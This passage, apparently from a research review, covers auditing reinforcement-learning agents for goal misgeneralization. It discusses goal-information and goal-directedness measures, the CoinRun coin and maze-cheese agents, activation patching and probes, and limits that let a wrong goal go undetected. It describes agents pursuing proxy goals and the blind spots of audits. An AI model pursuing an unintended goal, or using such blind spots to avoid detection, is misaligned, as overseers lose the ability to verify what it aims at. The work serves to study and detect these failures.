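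They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid of squares where an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff lies between the two corners, and wind pushes the agent one square closer to it on 30% of moves. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on cliff squares and −1 everywhere else. The first experiment used policies that randomly departed from the best action, with a frequency set by ε. The researchers scored each policy against the true reward, and then against the best-fitting utility function over squares that a small neural network could find. The scores are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

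| ε | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall toward zero as behavior becomes more random, as they should, but the gap in the first row is more surprising. A likely reason is that the least committed policies make most of their mistakes where mistakes lose little reward, while these agents slipped as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. The measure then gives an agent a low score for the true reward even if it usually takes the best step toward it.

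In the second experiment, all the policies were optimal and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the score generally fell because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares fits its path at least as well as the true reward does, and fewer policies would do well on that utility. This matters for an audit because the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the true one even when the agent behaves perfectly.

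The search can also miss the best-fitting utility function. When the goal was one square, the utilities it found scored 34.3 on average, while the true reward scored 37.8. The network can settle on a utility function that is better only than similar ones, so MacDermott and colleagues guarantee only a lower bound.

### What the score adds to a flat profile

If the mouse between two squares always goes right, it takes the same action wherever the cheese is, so its goal information about the cheese is 0 bits.

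Under the goal "reach the cheese", a least committed policy goes toward the cheese with some probability q. The real mouse does so in half of the cases, whenever the cheese happens to be on the right. The average log-probability of its moves is

½ log₂ q + ½ log₂(1 − q),

which is greatest at q = ½, where it equals −1. A random guess also gives −1, so the score is 0 bits. Under the goal "go right", the best policy in the family goes right with certainty. The log-probability is 0, and the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.

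| Mouse | Goal information about the cheese | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit (−1 if signed) | 0 bits |
| Always goes right | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Moves at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Goal information alone can't distinguish the last two mice, because both have a flat profile even though only one behaves consistently. The score for "go right" does distinguish them. An audit needs this kind of score as well, because a flat profile shows that the cheese doesn't affect the mouse's choice, and a high score for another goal suggests what the mouse is doing instead.

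The account explains little in this example because going right is both the action and the goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some utility defined on its own actions. "Go right" might describe a goal, a habit or a broken motor. To learn more, the auditor has to define the candidate goal by where the agent ends up and then vary the starting position. Suppose the mouse always moves right, even though it starts to the left of a marked square in half of the trials and to the right of it in the other half. Its score for "reach the marked square" is 0 bits, while its score for "move right" remains 1 bit per decision. The permeable wall in CoinRun served the same purpose.

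The choice of variables can also hide a goal. If the utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse that always goes right scores 0 for every possible utility. Similarly, an agent that obeys instructions, and is told to go left half of the time and right the other half, looks aimless if the utility depends only on where it ends up. The utility has to depend on the instruction as well. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. They also note that their measure describes behavior in only one set of situations. In mazes where the cheese is in the corner, the cheese goal and the corner goal get the same score. They suggest that scoring a policy after deliberate changes to its environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to future work.

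Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description of its goal. In a grid without cheese, every behavior serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so random wandering is as good as any plan. Their argument counts heavily against any claim to have found an agent's one true goal, but an auditor doesn't need to find one. If "this cheese" and "any cheese" would lead to the same actions in every situation that matters, the auditor needn't choose between them. If they would lead to different actions in one of those situations, the auditor can use it to test which goal fits.

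Another response is to measure whether an agent pursues a goal without naming the goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to come from nearly optimizing a randomly drawn reward function with how likely it is to be drawn at random. They estimate the ratio with a trained classifier. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was, which goal-directed policies tended not to do. A high ratio suggests that an agent pursues some goal but doesn't identify which one, so the ratio alone can't show that the goal is wrong.

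### Coins collected in passing

An agent can also behave as though it has the right goal when it doesn't. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still hits it sometimes, so a success rate means little without a baseline.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that ignored the coin and moved right, up and to the right, or down and to the right got it in 55.50%. Even if the agent's whole lead of 3.63 percentage points came from seeking coins, it would amount to only about 8% of the coins the baseline missed. Armstrong and colleagues think the lead may come just from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they watched the agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind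 it.

Neither this baseline nor the invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used settles whether the coin itself slightly attracts the agent. The invisible coin is the cleaner test because the same skilled agent plays in both conditions and only the coin's visibility differs.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to automate the search for candidate goals. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any reward information for the new levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose the coin function by picking between two pictures, and further training on it raised the success rate to 71.70%. The developers reported this result themselves, for a proprietary algorithm in one game, but it suggests that an auditor does not always have to think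 of the rival goals without help.

Arghal and colleagues applied tests of this sort to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which navigated small grids presented as text. They reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. A fixed preference for one direction or corner would have changed performance. The agent made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, which illustrates another risk of judging by behavior, that failure may come from a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its measured capabilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and worse than random scores below 0, so this measure keeps the sign that MacDermott and colleagues drop.

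Arghal and colleagues then placed a useless key in some grids. In one layout, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In another, the key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, and the agent collected it in 67.3% of runs, which the researchers interpret as a bias toward the key. But an agent with no such bias would still collect the key whenever it took that path, perhaps half the time. The 67.3% should therefore be compared with how often the agent took the same path with the key removed. The researchers ran such a control and found that the agent's paths often differed between the two conditions, but their results table gives only success and accuracy for the control and lists its pickup rate as not applicable.

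## The third view: look for the goal inside the network

An agent's inputs and actions don't show how it computes those actions. Suppose two maze networks take a target's coordinates as input, and an auditor who tests them only in small mazes finds that both take the route to the target at every fork. One network works out the route in any maze, but the other heads for the top-right corner in large ones. The two still have the same goal-information profile and the same goal-directedness score on the auditor's tests. Nobody can test every input, but the way a network computes its actions may show what it would do on the untested ones.

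Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong goal may also behave well because good behavior serves that goal for now. Some researchers have therefore searched for goals in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maze agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer passes small filters over a picture and produces grids of numbers, called channels, each of which shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these channels in mazes with the cheese in different places and picked out by eye 11 whose activations moved with the cheese.

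A pattern that moves with the cheese might still have no effect on the mouse, so the researchers tested whether the 11 channels influenced its actions. They recorded the channels' activations on a second maze, substituted them into the network as it ran on the original maze, and let the remaining layers compute an action. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the second maze had the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

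The cheese was in the same position in both mazes used for the 11% figure, so the channels also carry something besides its position. Subtracting the 11% from the 40% therefore gives a better estimate of the cheese's influence through these channels than the 40% alone.

A second test covered every free square in 30 mazes. Copying from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the position of the cheese made no clear difference. Mini and colleagues describe these results as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the chosen channels tracked only the cheese. The effect may be larger at forks than on average, because in most squares the mouse has little choice about where to go.

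They then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value and leaving the other 32,767 unchanged. Each position in a channel corresponds to a region of the maze, and the mouse often went to the region matching the edited position and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

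To compare edits, the researchers took the direct path to each square of a maze without cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. Because these averages are per step, a mouse that took each of ten steps with probability 0.695 would complete the direct path only about 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

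Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to step toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector", calculated by comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme corner, drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away.

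Adding the cheese vector had no effect, which suggests that it does not set how strongly the network pursues cheese. A better explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting it led to the same behavior as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The channels therefore seem to record a fact about the maze, the location of the cheese. Whether that information guides the mouse depends on the later layers.

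### Goal information inside the network

Copying activations applies the idea of goal information to one part of a network. The auditor keeps the picture fixed and changes only the activations of certain channels, whereas for an ordinary profile the auditor keeps the state fixed and changes the goal.

Let π_c(a|s) be the agent's average action probabilities at state s after the auditor copies in activations from various mazes with the cheese at position c. If position c has probability p(c), and π̄(a|s) is the average of π_c(a|s) over all positions, the internal counterpart of goal information is

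Σ_c p(c) D_KL[π_c(a|s) ‖ π̄(a|s)].

This quantity is zero if the position of the cheese in the source maze doesn't affect the action. Using several source mazes for each position averages out the effects of their walls. Mini and colleagues counted changes in the most likely action rather than calculating this quantity, so the formula extends their experiment. But their comparison of 40% with 11% tests for the same dependence.

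A low value is harder to interpret here than in an ordinary profile, because the picture still shows the real cheese and circuits outside the copied channels can respond to it. If either of two circuits could bring the mouse to the cheese on its own, replacing the activations of one might change nothing.

Decoding a goal from activations is a different kind of test. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict something, such as the goal's position, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

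In the hypothetical example at the stem of the T, InfoBot's code carried 1 bit about the goal and the action carried none. The same could happen with the maze network trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. The cheese is visible in the network's input, so a probe could locate it from the pixels alone, even though this network doesn't pursue cheese placed elsewhere.

A close match between activations and actions also doesn't show that the activations cause the actions. Suppose two channels both carry the direction of the target, but only one affects the output. An obedient agent's turns would match both channels perfectly. The auditor could find the one that affects the output by replacing each channel's activations separately, since only one replacement would change the turn.

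### Channels that push the mouse

A probe can also be accurate in training mazes without correctly identifying what the activations represent. An informal follow-up on the same maze network found an example in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. When the cheese was in its training region, a total activation above 30 in this channel meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. A probe trained on those mazes could therefore use the channel to predict that the cheese lay that way.

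When the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time at decision squares where the activation was high, and it usually moved away from the cheese. Similarly, when channel 73 was highly active outside the training conditions, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, although the path to the cheese led right in only 33%. These channels seem more to push the mouse in one direction than to record where the cheese is. That push led to the cheese in training mazes but often to the corner elsewhere.

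Setting channel 121 to zero tested whether the channel caused the upward moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, this raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. The mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up in such mazes, so weakening any upward push should help. The result is good evidence that the channel drives the mouse up, but weaker evidence that the wrong goal is located there. It identifies a point where the failure affects the mouse's actions, but doesn't explain why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner.

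### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept moving right, whereas an actor that pursued high estimates from the critic would have stayed there or come back.

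The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An auditor who examined only the critic would wrongly predict that the agent would stop at the wall. Although the critic helped shape the policy, a proxy goal in the critic does not necessarily guide the agent's actions.

There is also a theoretical reason not to treat information about value as information about action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a high-level policy chooses a subgoal and a low-level policy acts on a compressed description of that subgoal, Z. Earlier methods trained this description to predict value, on the assumption that it would then contain what the low-level policy needed.

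The simplest counterexample is an agent on a number line that can step left or right and loses a point at every step until it reaches its goal. The value of a state s depends only on its distance |s − g| from the goal g. The state therefore has the same value whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, and a description that contains only the distance predicts that value perfectly. But the description does not distinguish the two goals, which require opposite actions.

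Hyeon and colleagues measure what is missing as

Δ_A = I(A;G|S,Z),

where A is the best action. This is the goal information that remains in the action for someone who already knows the state and the description. Since Z is calculated from the state and the goal, the total divides exactly:

I(A;G|S) = I(A;Z|S) + I(A;G|S,Z).

The two goals are equally likely, so the total is 1 bit. A description that contains only the distance preserves none of it, while one that contains the signed difference s − g preserves all of it.

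The experiment tested the effect on a 4 × 4 grid where an agent carries colored cubes to target squares. The grid is small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Across many possible descriptions of the goal, success followed Δ_A much more closely than it followed the corresponding loss of information about value. Descriptions that gave directions without distances tended to work, while one that gave only the value did poorly.

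They then trained descriptions together with the low-level policy in simulated robot tasks. This raised the success rate from 16% to 41% in one task with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% in the corresponding task with four. Giving the low-level policy the full subgoal, which loses no information, achieved only 23% with three cubes. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail that makes subgoals hard for the high-level policy to predict. So an agent can have all the information it needs about its goal and still use it poorly.

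These experiments show that choosing an action can require facts about a goal that estimating value does not. A probe can therefore recover the value of a state, or the distance to a goal, without recovering the information that determines the agent's next action. The experiments don't explain why the CoinRun actor and critic learned different proxies.

### Policies that a person can read

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a policy in a form that people can read. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that each compare one feature of the observation with a threshold, and every branch ends in an action. If no test uses a feature, that feature cannot affect the action. An auditor can check this without using a probe or running the agent.

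The usual way to get such a tree is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behavior. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that the tree may then behave quite differently from the network. An auditor could find a sensible rule in the tree while the network follows a different one. Their method, SYMPOL, applies reinforcement learning directly to the tree, so the tree the auditor reads is the policy that acts. SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, compared with 1,000 for a well-known method that fits a tree afterwards.

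Marton and colleagues used it to examine an agent in DistShift, a small grid environment with a goal and patches of lava. They could see from the tree that the agent had learned a rule that would not generalize. They confirmed the failure by moving the goal and the lava, then retrained the agent on varied layouts. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents the same case as an example of detecting goal misgeneralization.

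Here the auditor found the faulty rule first and then used the changed environment to confirm it, which is the order an audit needs. But the method works only if a person can interpret the features, as with a test such as "is there a wall ahead?" The maze agent receives a 64 × 64 color picture, or 12,288 numbers, and a tree of thresholds on single pixels would probably reveal little about whether the agent was looking for cheese.

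### When a wrong belief looks like a wrong goal

An agent that moves away from its goal may be pursuing something else, or may be wrong about where the goal is. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, but the agent believes it is one square further to the right. A step to the right is then a mistake on the real grid but reasonable given the agent's belief.

Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these cases in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had tested on text grids. They trained a probe to predict what each square contained from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. The decoded map was right for about 70% of squares. It showed the agent and the goal only approximately, often marking several neighboring squares, and was less reliable about walls. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the squares the probe rated most likely to contain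 the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% on the most maze-like grids to 88.4% on grids with few obstacles. Arghal and colleagues conclude that imperfect beliefs explain many of the apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

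That is plausible, but the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right, even if the agent has never used it. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were right on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. The decoded map must therefore have made more right moves look wrong than the reverse, and overall it predicts the agent's behavior less well than the real grid does.

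Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the agent and a single square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates gives any move more chances to count as right. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that have equally large random errors would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's own beliefs.

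Copying activations between runs could provide more direct evidence. In a preliminary attempt, the researchers did this with grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Copying a single layer at the text positions where the probe had worked did not change the action probabilities. They changed only when the researchers copied all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the action. Copying every layer at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence about which internal map, if any, the model uses. The researchers leave the causal link open.

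The time of measurement matters too. The decoded map was 75% accurate before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% accurate afterward. Over the same interval, another probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An auditor who measured only after the reasoning might conclude that the agent had a poor idea of its surroundings, when it may have finished using the map.

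Some evidence from the maze agent counts against a simple false belief. If the mouse went to the top-right corner because its network mistakenly registered the cheese there, the cheese-tracking channels should indicate that corner. But in the examples that Mini and colleagues show, these channels follow the real cheese around the maze. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually still headed for the top right. This suggests the network can register distant cheese without the mouse going to it. But other circuits also respond to cheese, and nobody has checked whether they locate it correctly.

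The distinction affects what a developer should do. Better perception would help an agent that misjudges where its goal is, but it might make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

### What a search inside can miss

Mini and colleagues chose their 11 channels by looking at them, and they acknowledge that this may have favored channels with larger effects on the action. They also adjusted the strength of the single-activation edit by hand on one maze. Neither choice invalidates the copying experiment, but another researcher might have picked other channels. Real cheese also affected the agent more than the 11 channels did, which shows that they were not the whole mechanism.

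Methods that work on the maze network may not carry over to larger networks without much more effort. The clearest interventions come from the maze network, which has only 3.5 million parameters and an input that people can easily see and understand. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, the simple intervention failed at the same positions where the probe succeeded.

Knowing what to look for also helped the researchers. They could move the cheese and see which activations moved with it. The top-right corner is always in the same place, so this method can't find channels that track it. The top-right vector influences the mouse, but it does not identify channels that represent the corner as a goal. An auditor who doesn't already suspect the corner would have even less information to work with.

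A network might not represent its goal separately. For example, a mouse could always go right because a fixed number in the network's last layer favors that action. No activation would then vary with the goal, so a probe could not detect it.

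## Would a goal-information profile expose the maze agent?

The obvious way to audit the maze agent is to move the cheese, since the agent can see it and its developers wanted the agent to reach it. An auditor can treat the cheese's position as the goal G and the walls and the mouse's position as the state s, then measure how much the agent's next step depends on G. Based on other measurements of these networks, the profile would probably be almost flat for the n = 1 and n = 2 networks, which did not pursue cheese far from the corner, and patchy for the 5 × 5 network. Nobody appears to have published a goal-information profile of the maze agent, or of any other agent known to misgeneralize.

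### Moving only the cheese

The auditor takes one maze, puts the mouse on an open square, and places the cheese on each of the other open squares in turn. The network's action probabilities for all these placements give the goal information for that mouse position. The auditor repeats this for every possible mouse position. The largest mazes, at 25 × 25, have roughly 340 open squares, so a full profile takes about 115,000 runs of the network. The network has no memory, so the auditor can test each picture of the maze separately.

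The network has 15 outputs, because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for all their games, but the mouse has only five possible actions. Mini and colleagues explain that two of the moves correspond to three outputs each, two correspond to one output each, and the other seven outputs keep the mouse still. The auditor has to add up the probabilities of equivalent outputs first, or a shift between two outputs that produce the same action would count as goal information.

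A perfect cheese-seeker's profile can also be worked out in advance. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one step from any square leads toward the cheese. The perfect agent's goal information at a square is therefore the entropy of that step's direction. At a dead end there is only one way to go, so the value is 0 bits. In a corridor with 300 possible cheese positions ahead and 36 behind, it is 0.49 bits. At a junction that divides the maze into three equal parts, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that ignores the cheese has 0 bits everywhere.

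Much of the necessary data may already have been computed. Mini and colleagues calculated the action probabilities at every open square of many mazes, with and without cheese, and drew them as maps of arrows. In 100 mazes they also put cheese on each open square in turn, but used only the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to the cheese. The audit would use the same kind of measurement and keep the probabilities at every mouse position. It could not start from the arrows, because each arrow shows the probability of going right minus that of going left, and up minus down, so different sets of probabilities can give the same arrow.

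### A calculation at one decision square

The following numbers are invented. A mouse stands at a decision square where one branch leads to the top-right corner and the other leads away from it. The auditor places the cheese on each branch equally often. When the cheese is on the corner branch, the mouse takes that branch 95% of the time. When the cheese is on the other branch, the mouse still takes the corner branch 80% of the time.

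The default policy takes the corner branch 87.5% of the time. With the cheese on the corner branch, the distance from the default is

0.95 log₂(0.95/0.875) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.125) ≈ 0.047 bits.

With the cheese on the other branch, it is

0.80 log₂(0.80/0.875) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.125) ≈ 0.032 bits.

The average is about 0.04 bits.

| Agent | Takes the corner branch when the cheese is there | Takes the corner branch when the cheese is on the other branch | Goal information |
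|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cheese-seeker | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Invented agent | 95% | 80% | 0.04 bits |
| Pure corner-seeker | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

Goal information of 0.04 bits at a square where 1 bit is needed is a clear warning. By Fano's inequality, an agent with so little goal information can choose the cheese's branch at most about 62% of the time, and this one does so 57.5% of the time. But the value in bits understates the cheese's influence. Moving the cheese changes the probability of taking the corner branch by 15 percentage points out of a possible 100, while the goal information is only 4% of its maximum. For small changes, goal information grows roughly with the square of the change in probability, so an auditor should report the probabilities as well as the bits.

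Now suppose that the cheese is always on the corner branch, as it was in training. There is only one possible goal, so the default policy is the same as the agent's policy under that goal, and every ratio in the formula is 1. The perfect cheese-seeker and the invented agent both have 0 bits, because a profile cannot detect dependence on something that never varies.

The 5 × 5 network's training mazes are more misleading, because the cheese's position did vary a little. In a separate 2023 statistical analysis of the network's behavior, Peli and Alex, who had worked with Mini, point out that the decision square was inside the 5 × 5 region in almost every case that could arise in training. An auditor who moved the cheese only within that region would probably find high goal information near the corner, since a mouse has to respond to the cheese's position to find it there. At forks farther away,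 every permitted cheese position would require the same step, so a value of 0 would be correct. The profile would show no problem, but it would contain no evidence about what happens when the cheese is elsewhere.

### Why recorded runs can mislead

Estimating goal information from recordings of the agent would take less work than running the experiment, but the goals in such recordings are not independent of the states, as in the left arm of the T. With the invented numbers above, the cheese is on the other branch in half of all runs, but in 80% of the runs where the mouse enters that branch.

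In the runs that Mini and colleagues collected for their statistics, each maze appeared once, with the cheese in one place. Each state, defined by the walls and the mouse's position, therefore has only one recorded goal, so the estimated goal information is 0 regardless of the agent.

Pooling the mazes to get more variation can produce the opposite error. A decision square is one where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Suppose the corner is up and the cheese is to the right in half of the mazes, and the reverse in the other half. A mouse that always heads for the corner and ignores the cheese would go up exactly when the cheese is to the right. The pooled runs would show 1 bit of information between the cheese's direction and the mouse's step, the same as for a perfect cheese-seeker. Yet the cheese has no influence on the step. The two are correlated because the maze's layout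 determines both.

Moving the cheese in a fixed maze removes this correlation. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, who also worked on the six-room study with van Dijk, call the quantity that such an experiment measures information flow. Written for this case, it is

Σ_g p(g) Σ_a p(a|do(s),do(g)) log₂ [ p(a|do(s),do(g)) / Σ_g′ p(g′) p(a|do(s),do(g′)) ].

The "do" means an experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. For a network without memory, p(a|do(s),do(g)) is the network's output for the edited picture, so information flow equals goal information with p(g) chosen by the auditor.

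### Nearby cheese and distant cheese

The behavior of the 5 × 5 network gives a fairly good idea of where its goal information would be high. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict from a maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used the 5,239 runs with a decision square. With just three distances as features, the regression predicted the result correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

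The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The researchers also left out each distance in turn.

| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

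The distance between the cheese and the corner clearly matters most for the prediction. The other two are strongly correlated (0.886), so when one is missing, the other can provide most of the same information. The small drops are therefore weak evidence of how much either one influences the mouse.

Hand-made changes to the mazes give better evidence. Peli and Alex lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to take its first step toward the cheese. They had much less success isolating the effect of the straight-line distance between those two squares. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out of the prediction made no difference. The group's paper says that seeing cheese close by activates the mouse's pursuit of it, but the evidence for this is weaker than for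 the effects of path length and of the corner.

The top-right corner can strongly affect whether the mouse goes to the cheese. Mini and colleagues report that the mouse went four squares out of its way to collect the cheese in one maze, but would not go two squares out of its way in another, where the cheese was farther from the top right. In a third maze, the mouse went to the top-right corner from a square only three squares north of the cheese.

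A goal-information profile of this network should therefore vary widely with distance, even at a single fork. In another invented example, the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, half of them down each branch. The mouse responds strongly only when the cheese is in one of five nearby places on the branch leading away from the corner.

| Position of the cheese | Number of places | Mouse takes the corner branch | Contribution to goal information |
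|---|---|---|---|
| Corner branch | 50 | 95% | 0.013 bits |
| Other branch, far away | 45 | 93% | 0.004 bits |
| Other branch, nearby | 5 | 10% | 0.126 bits |

The total is about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect cheese-seeker. Nearly 90% of it comes from the five nearby places. If the auditor had left those places out, the total would have been about 0.001 bits. The mouse is strongly attracted to nearby cheese and nearly indifferent to the rest, but a reader who saw only the total might think it has a weak interest in cheese everywhere. The auditor can prevent this mistake by keeping the separate contribution of each cheese position, which the formula already produces. Averaging over all the squares of a maze would hide even more detail.

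Measuring every square also helps test whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, which decision squares alone can't settle. Peli and Alex suspect that they do, so that the mouse might set out toward the corner and then turn aside once it gets near the cheese. A mouse with fixed values for the cheese and the corner, and a preference for earlier rewards, would respond to path lengths but not to straight-line distances. Peli and Alex think the data rule out this simple explanation, although they allow that a more complicated set of fixed values might still fit. At the decision square, a mouse with changing priorities can look exactly like one with fixed but complicated preferences. The two would differ in the squares that follow, which a full profile includes.

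### What a flat profile leaves open

If the n = 1 network had 0 bits at every fork outside the training region, the auditor would know that the cheese's position made no difference there. The mouse might be heading for the corner, following a fixed routine such as "go up when you can, otherwise go right", or moving at random.

The auditor has already calculated the default policy, which is enough to rule out random movement. If the mouse takes one branch 99% of the time wherever the cheese is, something other than chance determines its choice. If it takes each branch half the time, it either chooses at random or responds to something the auditor has not varied.

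Distinguishing a destination from a routine takes more work. The auditor can put the mouse on many squares and see whether its most likely steps all lead to the same place. In a maze without loops, the only route to the corner often includes steps down or to the left, and a mouse that only went up or right would get stuck. A mouse that takes those detours from most starting points is probably navigating to a destination.

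For the 5 × 5 network, that destination is not always the corner. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse stops well short of the top right and settles toward the bottom right. They first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided that "get the cheese" and "go to the top right" did not fully describe the mouse's goals. A flat profile would not have corrected that mistake, because it covers only the cheese.

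Within one maze, the auditor cannot measure the pull of the corner by moving it, as they can with the cheese. Each maze has only one top-right square, so the goal "reach the top-right square" has only one possible value, and its goal information is 0 bits even for a mouse that only seeks the corner. Cheese that never moves in training presents the same problem.

The corner, meaning the top-right open square, appears in different parts of the network's picture in mazes of different sizes, because the picture always covers a 25 × 25 grid and smaller mazes have extra wall around them. Peli and Alex note that the corner's position varies from level to level and is hard for a network to work out. But changing the size of the maze also changes the walls, the route and the distances, so an auditor who does this can't attribute a change in the mouse's behavior to the corner alone.

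Results for different maze sizes illustrate the difficulty. The 40% success rate with cheese in the bottom-right corner applies only to 15 × 15 mazes. It comes from *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the informal follow-up post that set channel 121 to zero. The same post reports that the unmodified mouse hardly ever found the cheese in that corner of 25 × 25 mazes. In the larger mazes the cheese is 24 squares from the top-right corner instead of 14, and the path to it is usually longer. Either distance could explain the drop, and so could a general loss of skill in large mazes.

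A small change to the walls would be a better experiment. To calculate their top-right vector, Mini and colleagues edited mazes to open a path to a higher point at the top right. An auditor could extend this to a maze with a fork whose two branches both end near the top right. One edit makes the left branch reach the highest point, and another makes the right branch reach it. If the edits are far from the fork and the mouse's step at the fork changes with them, the mouse is responding to where the top-right square is. The auditor would also need control edits that change the walls by a similar amount without moving the top-right square, since the mouse might respond to a branch's length or the number of openings in it. This would give something close to a goal-information profile for the corner. However, the auditor would have to suspect the corner already, and nobody seems to have tried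 the experiment.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The audit would be easier for the agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That figure comes from 102 runs and excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Both objects are in the picture, and an auditor can move either one independently, which can't be done with the corner.

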